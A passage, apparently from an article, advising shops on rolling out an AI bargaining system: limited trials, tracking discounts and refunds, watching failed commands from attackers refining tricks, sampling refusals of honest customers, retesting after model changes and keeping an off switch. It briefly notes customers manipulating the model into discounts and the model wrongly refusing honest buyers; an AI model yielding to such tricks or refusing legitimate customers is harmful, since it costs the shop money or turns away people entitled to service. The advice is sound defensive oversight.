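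A shop should launch the system in one branch with low limits, and expect more pranks at first. It should count all customers, including those who don't ask for a discount, and track how many ask, how many succeed and how much the shop gives away in discounts, refunds and credits. David C also advises watching for failed commands, because attackers usually need several attempts to perfect a trick. A person should review a random sample of refusals, since honest customers who leave without complaining won't appear in fraud figures.

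The shop could test whether bargaining raises total profits by alternating weekly between bargaining and posted prices. It should repeat all its tests whenever the model changes, because a new version may respond differently to the same instructions. Staff also need a way to turn bargaining off immediately. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Industry West turned it off during a holiday sale and sold at its advertised prices to avoid confusing customers about hidden discounts.
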